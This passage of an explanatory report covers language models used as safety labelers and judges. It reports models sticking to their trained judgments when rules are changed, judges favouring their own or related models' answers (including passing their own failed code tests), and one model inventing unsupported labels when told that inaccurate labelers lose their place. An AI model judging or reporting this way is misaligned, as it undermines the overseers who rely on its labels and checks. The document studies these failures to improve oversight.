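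On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed about 5%. They did about as well with no definition as with the original one. Most of them easily followed an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, so they could follow a definition that didn't involve their safety training. When the researchers replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with categories 1 and 2, the models changed more than twice as many verdicts.

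A developer can therefore write its own rules and still get labels that follow the standards another company trained into the model. If that company's commercial interests shaped those standards, they also affect the labels.

Berlin and Swanda's results are more encouraging. Their largest improvement came on real ChatGPT conversations, where replacing a paragraph-long definition of harassment with Cisco's full rules cut disagreement between two models from about 23 per 1,000 to 0.4. The two results are compatible because Cisco's rules mostly add exceptions, such as fiction with no real target, to familiar categories, while Alloula and colleagues reversed the categories.

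The models still disagreed on some items under the longer rules. In most of the disagreements that Berlin and Swanda sampled, each model cited a different clause of the same document. The pharmacology student's venom question is this kind of item, since one clause exempts education and another blocks toxicology. A person could settle these disagreements only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, and an employer's wishes can still influence that judgment.

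You can test whether a model follows a clause by running it on 200 items that the clause decides, then reversing the clause and running them again. If only 70 verdicts change, the model is mostly applying its own position on that subject.

The choice of model can also have the same effect as changing the rules. Suppose five models apply the same rules to the same items and flag 17%, 19%, 20%, 22% and 26% of them. A product team that picks the model flagging 17% has loosened the safeguard without changing the written rules. The owner of the labelling rules, rather than the product team, should choose the model using items that independent people have labelled, and should log every change of model or version.

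### Models that favor their own answers

A model that labels answers may be judging its own work or that of a close relative. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

self-preference = average rank from the other seven models − rank from the model that wrote it

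On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favored their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol). Models also ranked answers from their own family, including their own, 1.27 places higher than models outside the family did. Showing the name of the model that wrote each answer reduced self-preference by 0.09 places, so hiding names is not a remedy.

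The 1.22 figure is slightly higher than a model's actual departure from a neutral judge. A model that moves its own answer up also moves the others down, so the other seven models rank each answer slightly too low. If all eight models favor themselves equally, each raises its own answer by about 1.07 places.

Physicians had not finished checking the answers, so the comparison shows only that models disagree with each other about their own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a related criticism of earlier tests, that a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better.

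Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. They counted how often a judge wrongly passed failures. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code tests as those of unrelated models. But both rates were small, since 97% of all its verdicts were right, and a strong model's failures may also be harder to spot. Among answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was mostly between 7 and 15, though the effect disappeared in the easiest group. On simple instructions such as "no commas", the effect was much smaller and for most models could have been due to chance.

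A panel of five models from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. On medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about four points out of 100 higher than such a panel's scores would suggest. Criteria about emergency referrals produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, which is worrying for safety work.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own answers, nine marked them down and three did neither to any clear extent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down the most, but its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, raised its own answers by 0.65 places in the test by Ansari and colleagues. Using a related model as the judge doesn't always avoid bias either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference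 for the related model in nine of 12 pairings among models built on Qwen that judged images and text.

These experiments mostly scored quality, so they don't show how often a model would excuse its own dangerous answer. A developer can measure that by having its own model and an outside model label the same answers, half of them from its own family. Suppose its model flags 12% of the family's answers and 18% of the others, while the outside model flags 16% and 17%. The lean toward the family is

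(18 − 12) − (17 − 16) = 5 percentage points

### One added sentence

A sentence about losing a job can change an AI model's labels, even though the model has no job to lose. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three models to label people's occupation, age and country from short texts. The study didn't test safety labelling, but the problem it found could arise there too.

The researchers gave ordinary people in the texts the names of 995 celebrities. Some texts contained no clue to the person's job, such as one about someone who had joined a choir, so the right answer was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation anyway in 17.0% of cases. Then Wang and Song added one sentence to the instructions:

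| Added sentence | Unsupported occupations |
|---|---|
| None | 17.0% |
| Work as fast as possible | 20.0% |
| Labelers with low accuracy lose their place on the project | 25.7% |
| A bonus for every answer other than "cannot determine" | 29.3% |

The percentages show how much higher the rate was for celebrities' names than for invented names in the same texts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at or near zero throughout, so only one of the three models has this fault. When a text contradicted what the models had learned about the celebrity, none of the three relied on memory.

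An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the fault, because 98.6% of the labels Luna gave without support in the text, under the standard instructions, were true of the celebrity. Hiding the name removed the problem, as did a reminder that the person only shared a name with someone famous. But the reminder also lowered Luna's accuracy at labelling gender from 85.9% to 77.7% on texts that gave the person's gender.

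A developer that switches from human labelers to AI models shouldn't paste its old instructions into the prompt. Warnings there about accuracy scores, bonuses or customers' complaints could change the labels, though Wang and Song didn't test complaints. The developer should also record the prompt in its log of rule changes and use separate test items for the answer "cannot tell".

### Labelers who train or secretly use a model

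In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% of data workers believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. Such a belief is enough to create a conflict of interest, even though it doesn't prove that a company plans to replace anyone.

If labelers expect to lose their work when a model does well, they have a reason to find errors when a vendor asks them to back-check it, since each error is an argument for keeping them. If they are instead writing the examples that train the model, they have little reason to take care over the hard ones. There is no evidence here that labelers act on either incentive, and their criticisms of the model may well be right.

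The developer can reduce the conflict by guaranteeing the labelers a fixed period of work whatever the result. It can also mix the model's labels with people's, so that no one checking a label knows whether it came from the model or a person. The developer should base the decision to replace the labelers on back-checks by people whose jobs don't depend on that decision.

Some labelers secretly use a model to do the labeling, and a few contractors reportedly lost their work for OpenAI because of it. These cases don't show how common the practice is, but a labeler who is paid for too little time has an obvious reason to paste the item into a chatbot. If the item contains a working attack, pasting it also leaks the attack.

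Secret use of the model is most damaging in a back-check. Suppose a model misses 100 harmful items and honest back-checkers would catch 80 of them. If 40% of the back-checkers' answers secretly come from the same model and repeat its mistakes, they catch only 48, and the model looks much better than it would have with honest back-checkers.

The tendency Alloula and colleagues found for models to stick to their usual judgments may help to catch labelers who copy a chatbot's answers. A test item can depend on a clause where the developer's rules differ from the usual ones. Someone who reads the clause will get the item right, while someone who copies a chatbot will often get it wrong. One wrong answer may only be a mistake, so the vendor should look for a pattern before accusing anyone. The vendor can also openly offer an approved model, as long as labelers submit their own answer first.

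### Choose who labels and who checks

| Labeler | Use it when | Before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| A model as first labeler | The rules settle most items, and there are many items or frequent rule changes | Reverse some clauses to see whether the verdicts change; have independent people check both passed and flagged items |
| A model from another developer as second opinion | The items are answers from the developer's own models, or the first model comes from the same family | Hide the first verdict; measure the second model's lean too |
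| People without a stake | The rules conflict, the models disagree, a miss could kill people, or someone must write the answer key | Pay them through someone other than the developer; don't show them the models' verdicts first |

A developer that doesn't want to send dangerous material to a competitor can run a downloadable model on its own machines. Berlin and Swanda found that, in most of their comparisons, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard agreed with a leading model about as often as other leading models did. If a second model refuses to judge an item, the developer should record "cannot tell" and send the item to a person, because a refusal doesn't mean the model judged the item harmful.

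Suppose two models from different developers disagree on 3% of a batch of 50,000 items, or 1,500 items. Independent specialists judge those, plus 1,000 chosen at random from the 40,000 that both models passed. At ten minutes an item and $50 an hour, the specialists' review costs about $20,800.

Specialists check the random 1,000 because the two models may miss the same harmful items. Even if the specialists find nothing harmful among them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 120 harmful items among the 40,000. That may be tolerable for insults but not for nerve agents, so specialists should read every item on the most dangerous subjects, even where the models agree.
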